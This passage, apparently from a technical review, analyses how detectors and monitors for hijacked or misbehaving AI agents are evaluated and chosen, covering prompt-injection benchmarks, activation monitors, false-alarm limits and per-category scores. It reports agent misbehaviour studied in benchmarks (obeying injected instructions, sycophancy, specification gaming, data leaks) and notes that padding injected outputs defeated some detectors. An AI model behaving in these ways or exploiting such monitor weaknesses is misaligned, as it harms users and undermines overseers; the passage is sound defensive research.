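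Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after weighting these by their relative cost. Applied to 1,000 agent sessions, it is

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts / c,

where c is the number of false alerts that one catch is worth. At a 2% attack rate, the behaviour-and-tools detector does more good than harm only if c is above 12.2. For the call-sequence detector, c has to be above only about 3.2. At their published thresholds, the behaviour-and-tools detector is the better of the two only if one catch is worth more than about 81 false alerts. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC can provide that figure.

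*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, a paper from October 2026, rejects both areas for uses in which false alerts must stay below a fixed share of all alerts. When negatives are plentiful, even a low false-positive rate can push false alerts above that share. AUPRC is based on the best precision at a minimum recall, but these uses need the best recall at a minimum precision. The paper instead measures recall under a cap on the share of alerts that are false, much as Musayev measured the highest recall at a precision of 90%.

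Metrics also differ in how reliably they can distinguish two detectors in a limited sample. In simulations, *Resolving Power* compared each metric's response to real improvements with its random variation. AUROC was generally better at telling classifiers apart, but AUPRC was better for choosing among high-quality classifiers when positives were rare. Many searches for a detector end with that kind of choice. The 2026 guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, by Liu and colleagues, repeats the older advice that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance and that precision-recall curves are often more informative.

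### Adjusting AUPRC to the expected attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues report AUROC alongside a version of AUPRC adjusted to a chosen attack rate. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, introduced this adjustment because fraud rates can change greatly from day to day, which changes AUPRC even if the detector stays the same. For each threshold, the method calculates the precision that the detector would have at the chosen prevalence p, using the formula given earlier. It then takes a weighted average:

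adjusted AUPRC = sum over thresholds of (gain in recall × precision at prevalence p).

The gain is the extra recall from lowering the threshold one step. On the AgentDrift test set, adjusting to a 2% attack rate amounts to counting each false positive about 49 times. The behaviour-and-tools detector's adjusted AUPRC is 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%.

Researchers can also discard positives until the test set has the right prevalence, but that wastes data. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and the uncertainty interval for this detector at 2% was about two and a half times as wide.

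The chosen prevalence can change which detector ranks first. Siblini and colleagues compared how several metrics ranked 30 models on each of four datasets with under 1% positives. With the reference prevalence set to 50%, the adjusted AUPRC gave rankings closer to those of AUROC than to those of the ordinary AUPRC. They advise choosing a realistic prevalence, or the lowest expected one to prepare for the worst case. The adjustment assumes that the safe and unsafe examples in deployment resemble those in the test set, so it does not correct for a different share of hard negatives.

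On AgentDrift, AUROC and AUPRC rank two detectors differently, the kind of disagreement McDermott and colleagues describe. AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 has a higher AUROC than the behaviour detector (0.856 against 0.830), but a much lower adjusted AUPRC at 2% (0.089 against 0.152). At thresholds that catch more than three quarters of hijacks, AlignmentCheck is more precise and raises 185 alerts per 1,000 sessions, compared with 294 for the behaviour detector. The behaviour detector's higher AUPRC must come from other thresholds, probably strict ones at which it catches few hijacks but raises few false alerts. In this case, AUROC is the better guide for a team that wants to catch most hijacks, and AUPRC is better for a team that can open only a few sessions.

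### New tools reverse the ranking

Both metrics can also mislead when the test sessions differ from those the detector will monitor, which can happen whenever an organisation gives its agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test set that use a tool seen in training, which is 100% on the standard split. They lowered it by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools from the detectors at test time, and changed nothing else.

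| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Call sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Call sequence, trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The first three detectors rank in the opposite order when no tools are known. Their order reverses at around 50% coverage, so a developer who chose the best of the three on the standard split would have the worst once most tools were new. When Abbasi and colleagues instead held out a whole domain with all its tools, the call-sequence detector again ranked last of the three in all five domains, and the behaviour detector ranked first.

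The call-sequence detector represents every unfamiliar tool by a single "unknown" symbol. No training session contains that symbol, so the network never learns how to score it, and it gives safe sessions in a new domain much higher scores. The behaviour-and-tools detector has a similar problem. When a session contains no familiar tools, every tool count is zero. That never happened in training, and it pushes the model's score towards an attack.

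Dropout largely fixes the call-sequence detector. During training, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool with the unknown symbol 20% of the time, so the network learned to work without the name. The share replaced is a hyperparameter, and dropout raised AUROC by only 0.007 on the standard split, so a grid search on that split could reject it by chance. A validation set with many new tools would make its benefit obvious.

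The reversal affects only detectors that depend on tool names or counts. The full-text detector kept an AUROC of at least 0.980 in every held-out domain, and the step-embedding detector kept at least 0.904. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler detectors.

Thresholds failed in more domains than rankings did. The step-embedding detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three held-out domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. Abbasi and colleagues tried resetting each detector's threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain so that it raised alerts at its former rate. This resembles Anthropic's practice of fixing the refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Resetting the thresholds reduced false alarms but could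 not restore the ranking, and at a 2% attack rate the call-sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks.

### A second benchmark

The five detectors trained on AgentDrift did even worse on another benchmark, AgentDojo, where they ranked runs no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. AlignmentCheck did rank them better than chance.

| Detector | AgentDrift, AUROC | AgentDrift, adjusted AUPRC at 2% | AgentDojo, AUROC |
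|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.520 |
| Call sequence | 0.936 | 0.382 | 0.513 |
| Behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.232 | 0.473 |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama 3.3) | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.930 |
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.152 | 0.482 |
| AlignmentCheck (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 0.817 | 0.072 | 0.934 |

A developer choosing from this table by AUROC or AUPRC on AgentDrift would pick the full-text detector. With its threshold set on AgentDrift, that detector flagged no AgentDojo runs, so it missed every hijack there. Adjusted AUPRC ranks the two versions of AlignmentCheck last, although they are the only detectors that work on both benchmarks. Here, the choice of data mattered far more than the choice between the two metrics.

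The full-text detector had learned how each benchmark was written. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary sessions and only 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, 99.6% of the compromised runs contain at least one of five fixed attack phrases, and none of the attack-free runs do. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same detector on AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.996 on that benchmark's unfamiliar user tasks, so AgentDojo's difficulty does not explain the failure to transfer.

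Several of the other detectors relied on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected output in AgentDrift cut the behaviour-and-tools detector's recall from 77% to 3% and the call-sequence detector's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

AlignmentCheck uses neither the text nor the length of tool outputs, which may be why it transferred. Its AgentDojo result may be somewhat optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. Even on AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule with Llama 3.3 would have a precision of only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 32% (uncertainty interval 20% to 59%), but the same model and rule reach only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

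## Activation monitors for agents: no detections within the alarm budget

A high AUROC was also a poor guide when the limit on false alarms was set first, as it is at Anthropic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited monitors that read a model's activations in four settings, two of which involve agents. Gao set each monitor's threshold on one group of safe cases, aiming to keep the false alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then measured recall and false alarms on separate test cases.

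| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether the stakes of an input are high | one input |
| LASR | whether a Llama model will refuse a request | one request |
| AgentDojo | whether a Qwen agent will carry out an injected instruction | up to ten attempts at one task under one attack |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a web agent will fail its task | one task template |

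In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only the visible text with one that uses activations and one that combines the two.

### None of 38 unsafe cases

In AgentDojo, the monitor scores the agent just after it receives a tool result containing the injected instruction and before it acts. In 38 cases, the agent obeyed the instruction in at least one attempt, and the monitor catches the case if any of those attempts scores above the threshold. 75 cases had at least one attempt in which the agent did not obey, and the monitor raises a false alarm if any of those attempts scores above the threshold. Both groups include the 31 cases in which the agent obeyed in some attempts but not in others.

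| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.786 | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text and last-token activations | 0.799 | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Activations averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

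The averaged monitor's AUROC of 0.922 is calculated over single attempts and the other three over whole cases, which explains part of the gap between them. Still, a developer who chose by highest AUROC in this table would pick the only monitor that caught nothing at the 5% limit.

That monitor raised no false alarms either, so its threshold may have been stricter than the test cases required. A lower threshold might have caught something, but a developer can't check that without labelled cases from the new tasks.

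When the limit was 10%, the other three monitors exceeded it, raising false alarms in 18.7% to 20.0% of safe cases. If the test cases had resembled the cases used to set the threshold, the last-token monitor would have had a chance of less than 1 in 500 of raising 14 or more false alarms, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The test tasks were new, and safe attempts on them probably tended to score higher.

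Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases, and labels the AgentDojo evidence insufficient because the test produced 38. Even if the averaged monitor had caught two more cases, its recall at the 5% limit would have been only 2 of 40, or 5%. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only one kind of attack, four groups of tools and one layer of one model. Gao does not claim to estimate how often activation monitors fail.

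### Two settings where activations helped

Activations were more useful in the two settings without agents. The table compares the text-only monitor with the one that also uses activations.

| Setting | AUROC, text only | AUROC, both | Recall at 5% limit, text only | Recall at 5% limit, both | Recall at 10% limit, text only | Recall at 10% limit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
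| LASR | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% | 74% | 78% |

On Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised recall at the 5% limit by 26 points. The gain at the 10% limit was small enough to be due to chance. About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% limit held on the 762 that did not (71% against 62%).

Gao had required a recall of at least 80% at both limits before treating a monitor as a working alarm, and neither monitor met this requirement. The 80% figure is Gao's own choice, and a team with no other safeguard might accept 64%. Both results are also retrospective, because researchers had already seen earlier results on these benchmarks.

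LASR also provides a case in which AUROC and recall moved in opposite directions. Gao retrained the activation monitor to maximise partial AUROC over false-positive rates from 0% to 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer selecting by full AUROC would therefore have kept the original monitor, which performed worse at that limit.

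This is only one example, and Gao tried it after looking at the test results. A version designed for the 5% limit had much lower recall than the original (57.4%, down from 71.9%). The example therefore shows that selecting by AUROC can go wrong, but not that training for partial AUROC reliably fixes the problem.

### False alarms per step and per task

An agent may take many steps in one task, and a monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n steps in a safe task has an independent probability p of setting off the monitor, the probability of at least one false alarm is

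1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, the rate per task is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20. To keep the rate per task at 5% over ten independent steps, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. With ten steps per task and a 5% false-positive rate per step, the rate per task is 5% if the same tasks set off the monitor at every step, and 50% if no task has more than one false alarm. Two monitors with the same false-positive rate per step can therefore differ tenfold in how many safe tasks they interrupt, and no metric calculated on separate steps can show this difference. A developer whose analysts review whole tasks should use each task's highest score to compare candidates and set thresholds.

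The same issue affects the AgentDojo results, where Gao counted up to ten attempts as one case. Gao later recalculated the results with fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, 6 of 31 with three, and 2 of 38 with ten. Extra safe attempts push up the highest safe score in a case, so the threshold has to rise. The set of unsafe cases also changes, because an agent with more attempts is more likely to obey at least once.

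Gao describes the ten-attempt version as a stress test for systems that retry tasks. It does not estimate how well a monitor would perform on an agent that tries each task once or one that stops at the first alarm. Developers need to decide which kind of agent they are building before they compare monitors, because both the threshold and the recall depend on it.

### Why 59 safe cases are the minimum for a 5% limit

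A developer who wants to be confident that a threshold respects a 5% limit needs a minimum number of independent safe cases. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest score among those cases. It fails if more than 5% of all safe cases would score higher, which happens only if none of the n sampled cases came from the top 5%. The probability of that is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence it must be at most 0.05, so

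n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4,

which rounds up to 59. The general formula replaces 0.95 with one minus the limit, which is why a 0.1% limit needs the 2,995 cases mentioned earlier.

| Limit on false alarms | Safe cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* also gives 59 cases but swaps the figures for two of its other examples. The correct figures are 29 cases for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.

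The web-agent monitor had only 23 safe task templates for setting its threshold. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, the true false-positive rate would have a 31% chance of exceeding 5% and a 9% chance of exceeding 10%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold at either limit, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao records this as an abstention. A search that recorded it as a false-positive rate of zero would reward the monitor for never flagging anything.

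The monitor ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874. The test set held 2,237 scored moments from 173 runs, but many moments came from the same run and several runs shared a template, so the scores represented only 28 safe templates, one fewer than Gao had planned.

Using only the minimum of 59 safe cases lowers recall, because the threshold must then be the highest safe score. The expected false-positive rate at that threshold is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, about a third of the limit. With 93 safe cases, the developer can use the second-highest score instead. Models Under Pressure had 69 safe cases, so its threshold also had to be the highest score, and the combined monitor's false-positive rate on the test set was only 0.7%. The strict threshold probably explains part of the monitor's low recall. A larger sample of safe inputs would have allowed a lower threshold without any change to the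 model.

LASR had 372 safe cases, and its threshold could be the 12th-highest score, so a strict threshold explains less of its shortfall. When Gao later set aside more of the LASR data for choosing the threshold, the monitor still missed its target.

The guarantee also requires that future safe cases come from the same population as the sample. AgentDojo's 100 safe cases were enough for both limits, but its false-alarm rate at the 10% limit was still about twice what Gao intended.

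Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a similar failure in DonkeyRail, a classifier that flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles the documents the agent retrieved. The resemblance can mean that an injected instruction is copying itself to the next agent, or that the user asked for a quotation. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two language models, and each threshold flagged none of its model's 192 legitimate replies. On replies to new request templates, the classifier flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The stricter threshold also caught only one of 19 replies that passed on a working instruction, compared with 11 at the default threshold.

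Each set of 192 replies came from only 24 templates. If replies to the same template tend to get similar scores, the effective sample was closer to 24 than to 192. A true alarm rate of almost 12% could still produce no alarms in 24 cases, so chance could explain the first model's 7.8% but is unlikely to explain the second model's 36%.

### Recall measured on a few unsafe cases

Unsafe cases are usually scarcer than safe ones. The margin of error on recall depends on the number of unsafe cases, n, regardless of how many safe cases the test set has. The table gives exact 95% intervals from the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation. The middle row shows the intervals for 20 and 34 cases caught out of 38.

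| Unsafe cases | If the detector catches about half | If it catches about nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 38 | 36% to 69% | 75% to 97% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 82% to 95% |

With ten unsafe cases, a detector that catches half of them could have a true recall of 20% or 80%. Even 38 cases are too few to rank the AgentDojo monitors that caught 20 and 22 of them. The averaged monitor's result is more informative. It caught none of the 38, which gives an exact confidence interval with an upper limit of 9%, so its recall at that threshold is almost certainly low on tasks like those in the test.

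A perfect score needs the same caution, because a detector that misses none of n unsafe cases could still have a true miss rate as high as m, where (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. For samples above about 30, m is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 38 cases and no misses, the miss rate could be almost 8%, and with 100 it could be 3%. With ten cases the rule is too rough, and the exact figure is 26%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for trials that report no side effects, and warns that such a result does not prove the treatment is free of them.

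By the same equation that gave 59 safe cases, a developer needs at least 59 unsafe cases to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 5% of unsafe cases. With only 59, the detector must catch every one, so a detector that makes errors needs more cases. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) applies this minimum to each class separately, for classifiers that may decline to decide, and notes that reaching it makes passing the check possible but doesn't guarantee it.

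Choosing between two detectors takes more data than checking one. Suppose their true recalls are 60% and 70% and their errors are independent. The developer needs about 350 unsafe cases for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At a prevalence of 1%, finding that many means labelling about 35,000 randomly sampled transcripts. The developer needs fewer unsafe cases if the detectors tend to miss the same ones, because the comparison depends on the few cases where they disagree.

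### Picking the luckiest of many candidates

Searching over many candidates makes the problem worse, because the highest measured recall is partly due to luck. The next table gives the selected candidate's expected recall on the validation set, assuming every candidate in the grid has a true recall of 60% and their errors are independent.

| Candidates | 10 unsafe cases | 38 unsafe cases | 100 unsafe cases |
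|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 69% | 66% |
| 20 | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| 100 | 94% | 79% | 72% |

With 20 candidates and ten unsafe cases, the developer would on average report a recall of 87% for a detector that catches 60% of unsafe cases. Candidates in a real grid often make the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation. All the candidates here are equally good, so choosing between them does no harm, but in a real grid luck can also put a weaker one first.

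Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated the inflation on simulated data in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. Each dataset had 40 samples with 6,000 random features. They used cross-validation to tune a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on each dataset. In 38% of the datasets, the best setting had an estimated error below 30%.

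Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation as a remedy, which resembles Musayev's nested splits. In each outer round, the developer holds out one fold, runs the whole search on the rest, including the search's own cross-validation, and scores the winner on the held-out fold. The developer then averages these scores to estimate the error, so no winner is scored on examples used to choose it. In their experiments, this estimate came very close to the true error.

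Nested cross-validation corrects the reported score but does not improve the choice. It also corrects only for the steps inside the loop, so if a developer runs it for several kinds of model and reports the best result, that score is inflated again. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns that putting the choice of method inside the loop takes a lot of computation and can give results that are hard to interpret.

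Repeated cross-validation improves the choice itself. The developer splits the data into folds several times and averages each candidate's scores, so that one lucky split matters less. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed searches from seven earlier studies and found that about 10% ended with a setting that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. In one of those studies, which varied the validation method, this failure was less common and less severe with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation set. More data also helped.

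Repeating cross-validation cannot make up for a lack of unsafe cases. If there are only ten, every round tests the candidates on the same ten, so a candidate that happens to do well on them will keep its advantage. For agents, all steps and attempts from one task also need to stay in the same fold. Otherwise a monitor can score well by recognising a task it saw in training.

A fresh test set that the developer uses only once gives an unbiased score for the selected monitor. Gao followed this rule on AgentDojo and fixed the layer, the way of combining activations and the thresholds before running the test. Gao also chose the last-token monitor as the main one in advance, and kept that choice even though the averaged monitor had a higher AUROC.

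Some recent evidence suggests that reusing a test set does little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks and compared tuning on validation data with tuning on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy on every task, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and it barely changed the models' ranking. Both methods chose the same setting in 41% of runs on one image task and 48% on the other. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model searches on 58 datasets, measured an average inflation of 0.11 percentage points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80.

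Those figures are for accuracy, which uses every example in the test set. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.3 points, while a recall of 60% measured on 38 unsafe cases has a standard error of 8 points. Chance is therefore much more likely to affect which setting scores best on recall. Consistent with this, Fregonara and colleagues found that the two methods chose the same setting in only about 12% of runs on one of the language tasks, which had much less data than the larger image task.

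A fresh test set also takes unsafe cases away from training and validation. If the developer has 100 and keeps 38 for the test, 62 remain. If there are too few to set any aside, the developer can at least widen the confidence interval for the winning candidate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) shows how to compute a valid interval for the best of several candidates, even when their errors are related.

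## Many kinds of harm in one score: averages over categories and scenarios

Most detectors have to find several kinds of harm. Unsafe test cases are scarce, and calculating recall separately for each kind leaves even fewer cases per estimate, so developers often pool them into a single recall score. A detector can then do well on the unsafe class as a whole and still miss nearly every case of one kind.

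### Pooled, macro and weighted averages

Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsafe transcripts of three kinds.

| Kind of harm | Cases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Harassment | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Sabotage | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The pooled, or micro, average adds up the counts before dividing, which gives 964/1,000, or 96.4%. The macro average is the plain average of the three recalls, 66%. The support-weighted average multiplies each recall by that kind's share of the cases (its "support") and adds the results. For recall, this always equals the pooled average; here, 0.9 × 98% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.01 × 10% = 96.4%. The worst recall is 10%.

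For F1, the pooled and support-weighted averages can differ. Suppose the detector also names the kind of harm, and raises 18 false alarms for fraud, nine for harassment and 200 for sabotage. The three F1 scores are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.01. Pooling the counts gives 0.88, the macro average is 0.63 and the support-weighted average is 0.96. The support-weighted average barely reflects the 200 false alarms because sabotage has only 1% of the weight.

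The choice of average can also decide which detector a developer keeps. A second detector catches 96% of the fraud and 90% of each of the other two kinds. Its pooled recall is 95.4%, lower than the first detector's, so a developer who selects by pooled recall keeps the first. Its macro recall is 92%, against 66% for the first, so a developer who selects by macro recall keeps the second. The first catches 18 more frauds and the second catches eight more acts of sabotage, so the second is the better choice if missing an act of sabotage is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing a fraud. Macro recall gives a missed act of sabotage 90 times the weight of a missed fraud, because fraud is 90 times as common in the test set.

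Like Google DeepMind's weighted error, the macro average depends on how finely the developer divides the cases. If the developer split fraud into nine types of 100 cases each, all with a recall of 98%, the first detector's macro recall would rise from 66% to 89% even though it would catch the same cases. The recall on sabotage is also very uncertain because it is based on only ten cases (the exact 95% interval is 0.3% to 45%).

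### Four monitors on three kinds of misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as monitors. Each monitor reads a task and another model's answer, sometimes with that model's reasoning, and decides whether the answer contains misbehaviour. The benchmark has 1,505 misbehaving answers, each paired with a benign answer to the same kind of task.

| Category | Misbehaving answers | Examples |
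|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 586 | helping with a harmful request, writing insecure code |
| Sycophancy and bias | 481 | adopting a wrong answer that the user suggested |
| Specification gaming | 438 | exploiting a loophole in how someone will check the work |

For the sycophancy cases, Yang and colleagues asked a model a question with a known answer, then asked it again with a misleading hint, such as a user's confident guess. They kept a case only if the model was right without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it, which separates sycophancy from ordinary mistakes. For specification gaming, they added temptations to existing tasks, for example by telling the model that the system would trust the model's own report of whether the tests had passed.

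They ran 22 models, mostly inexpensive ones because a monitor has to read so much text. The overall miss rate ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The next table shows four of the models, each prompted to give only a verdict.

| Monitor | Misses, overall | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Gaming | False alarms, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
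| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 6% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 1% | 33% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 14% | 49% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 49% | 29% | 18% | 32% |

DeepSeek-V3 misses 17% overall, but its rate is 1% for safety violations and 33% for sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini has the opposite profile, missing most often in the category where DeepSeek-V3 misses least often. GPT-4o-mini ranks last of the four monitors overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first, but on specification gaming GPT-4o-mini misses 18% to Gemini's 21% and wrongly flags 50% of the benign answers to Gemini's 55%. A developer worried mainly about specification gaming would therefore be slightly better off with GPT-4o-mini than with Gemini, although neither is much use if it flags half of the benign answers.

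It is also unclear how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure. Weighting DeepSeek-V3's three miss rates by the number of cases gives 14%, and weighting them equally gives 15%, but the published figure is 17%.

Selecting by the overall miss rate can also lead to the wrong prompt. In a second version of the test, the monitor had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported. DeepSeek-V3's overall miss rate fell from 17% to 13%, so selecting by that rate would favour the new prompt. But its miss rate on sycophancy rose from 33% to 37%, so selecting by the worst category would favour the old one. Yang and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is often spread across a whole answer, which would leave the monitor no single passage to quote. The new prompt also raised DeepSeek-V3's false-alarm rate from 41% to 53%.

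### A better F1 and more missed gaming

Yang and colleagues also trained monitors, and their results illustrate the choice a developer faces between versions of one model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on different parts of a corpus of 153,581 examples, and tested every version on six groups of cases, two from each category. The table shows the original model and three of the six fine-tuned versions. The averages weight the six groups equally, and the F1 is calculated from those averages, assuming that half of the cases involve misbehaviour.

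| Training data | Average misses | Average false alarms | F1 | Highest miss rate in any group | Gaming in code: misses | Gaming in code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37% | 25% | 0.67 | 60% | 43% | 47% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 44% | 11% | 0.67 | 73% | 44% | 19% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 11% | 50% | 0.75 | 16% | 15% | 79% |
| Whole corpus | 30% | 6% | 0.80 | 78% | 78% | 0.7% |

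Selection by F1 picks the version trained on the whole corpus. On average, this version has fewer misses and far fewer false alarms than the original model, but it misses 78% of the specification gaming in code, compared with 43% for the original. The average improves because the miss rate falls steeply in other groups, for instance from 60% to 19% for sycophantic answers to questions. Yang and colleagues describe specification gaming as unseen in training, so this failure resembles that of Gemini probes on long attacks, which were absent from the probes' validation data.

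A developer who selected by the worst group's miss rate would choose the version trained on sycophantic answers. Its miss rate is at most 16% in every group, but it flags half of all benign answers, and 79% of those in the group for gaming in code. As with worst-class recall, the developer also needs to set a limit on false alarms.

The original model's lower miss rate on gaming is of limited value because the model hardly distinguishes gaming from honest code, flagging 57% of the gaming and 47% of the honest code. The version trained on the whole corpus separates them better, at a much stricter cut-off, flagging 22% of the gaming and 0.7% of the honest code. The version trained on harmful questions does best in this group, flagging 56% of the gaming and 19% of the honest code, but its F1 over all six groups is no higher than the original model's, so a developer who looked only at overall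 F1 would have rejected it.

That version could be more useful as a second monitor than as a replacement. Suppose the developer runs it alongside the version trained on the whole corpus and flags an answer if either one flags it. In each group, the pair misses no more than the better of the two does alone, and its false alarms are at most the sum of theirs. Based on the published rates, the pair's highest miss rate would be at most 44% instead of 78%, and its F1 would be at least about 0.80, the same as the best single version. Running both would take twice the computation and could raise the false-alarm rate from 6% to as much as 16%. Many developers would find that too high on real traffic, where misbehaviour is rare, though the benign answers in this benchmark are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

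### When the category gives the answer away

If some categories are mostly unsafe and others are mostly safe, a detector can also get a good pooled score by recognising the category.

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that predicts when an agent is about to leak data. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It uses these and the task category to look up the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alarm if that probability is above a threshold. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations (36 of 38) and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs (four of 34).

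The full dataset, including the training runs, has four categories of task.

| Category | Runs | With a violation | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A rule that flagged every run in the first two categories and none in the others, without looking at what the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The monitor's figures are almost the same. It may well do more than recognise the category, but we can't tell from its headline scores. The paper compares the monitor with a language model that judges one step at a time, which caught 52.6% of violations with 38.2% false alarms. The simple rule would have beaten that model by about as much as the monitor did.

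The headline score also barely reflects performance on system administration and debugging. These two categories supply six of the 186 violations, so the test set probably had only one or two violations from them. A monitor that could not detect leaks in these categories would lose about three percentage points of recall for each one it missed.

Breaking down the results by category would help, but only data handling has a reasonable number of both violations and safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori would need safe communication runs to measure false alarms there, and more violations in the technical tasks to measure misses. Some of the communication runs they labelled as violations may actually be safe, because the labels depend on which tools the agent used. A run in which the agent removed the private details before sending an e-mail could still count as a violation.

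### Kinds of harm that nobody has labelled

Developers can calculate recall by category only if someone has labelled the cases by category. Even then, a category can contain several types of misbehaviour. The gaming category in AutoMonitor-Bench combines fourteen, with about 31 cases each on average, so a monitor could fail on one type without much effect on the category's recall.

In medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in 2020. One of their examples was a model that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, than on patients without one. The label "collapsed lung" covered both groups, so the overall score did not show that the model was weakest on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

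Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, tested how strongly common metrics depend on the largest subtype of a rare class. They took 16 datasets with many classes, merged the more common classes into one large class and the rest into one rare class, and removed examples from the rare class so that each subtype was half the size of the one before. They trained a random forest on the two merged classes without subtype labels, but they knew every example's subtype.

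They then calculated each metric three times: on the full test set, with only the largest rare subtype included, and with only the smallest. The table shows how closely the full score tracked the other two across the datasets. In the weighted versions, each subtype has the same total weight, much as in a macro average.

| Metric | Correlation with largest subtype | Correlation with smallest subtype |
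|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Weighted AUROC | 0.90 | 0.66 |
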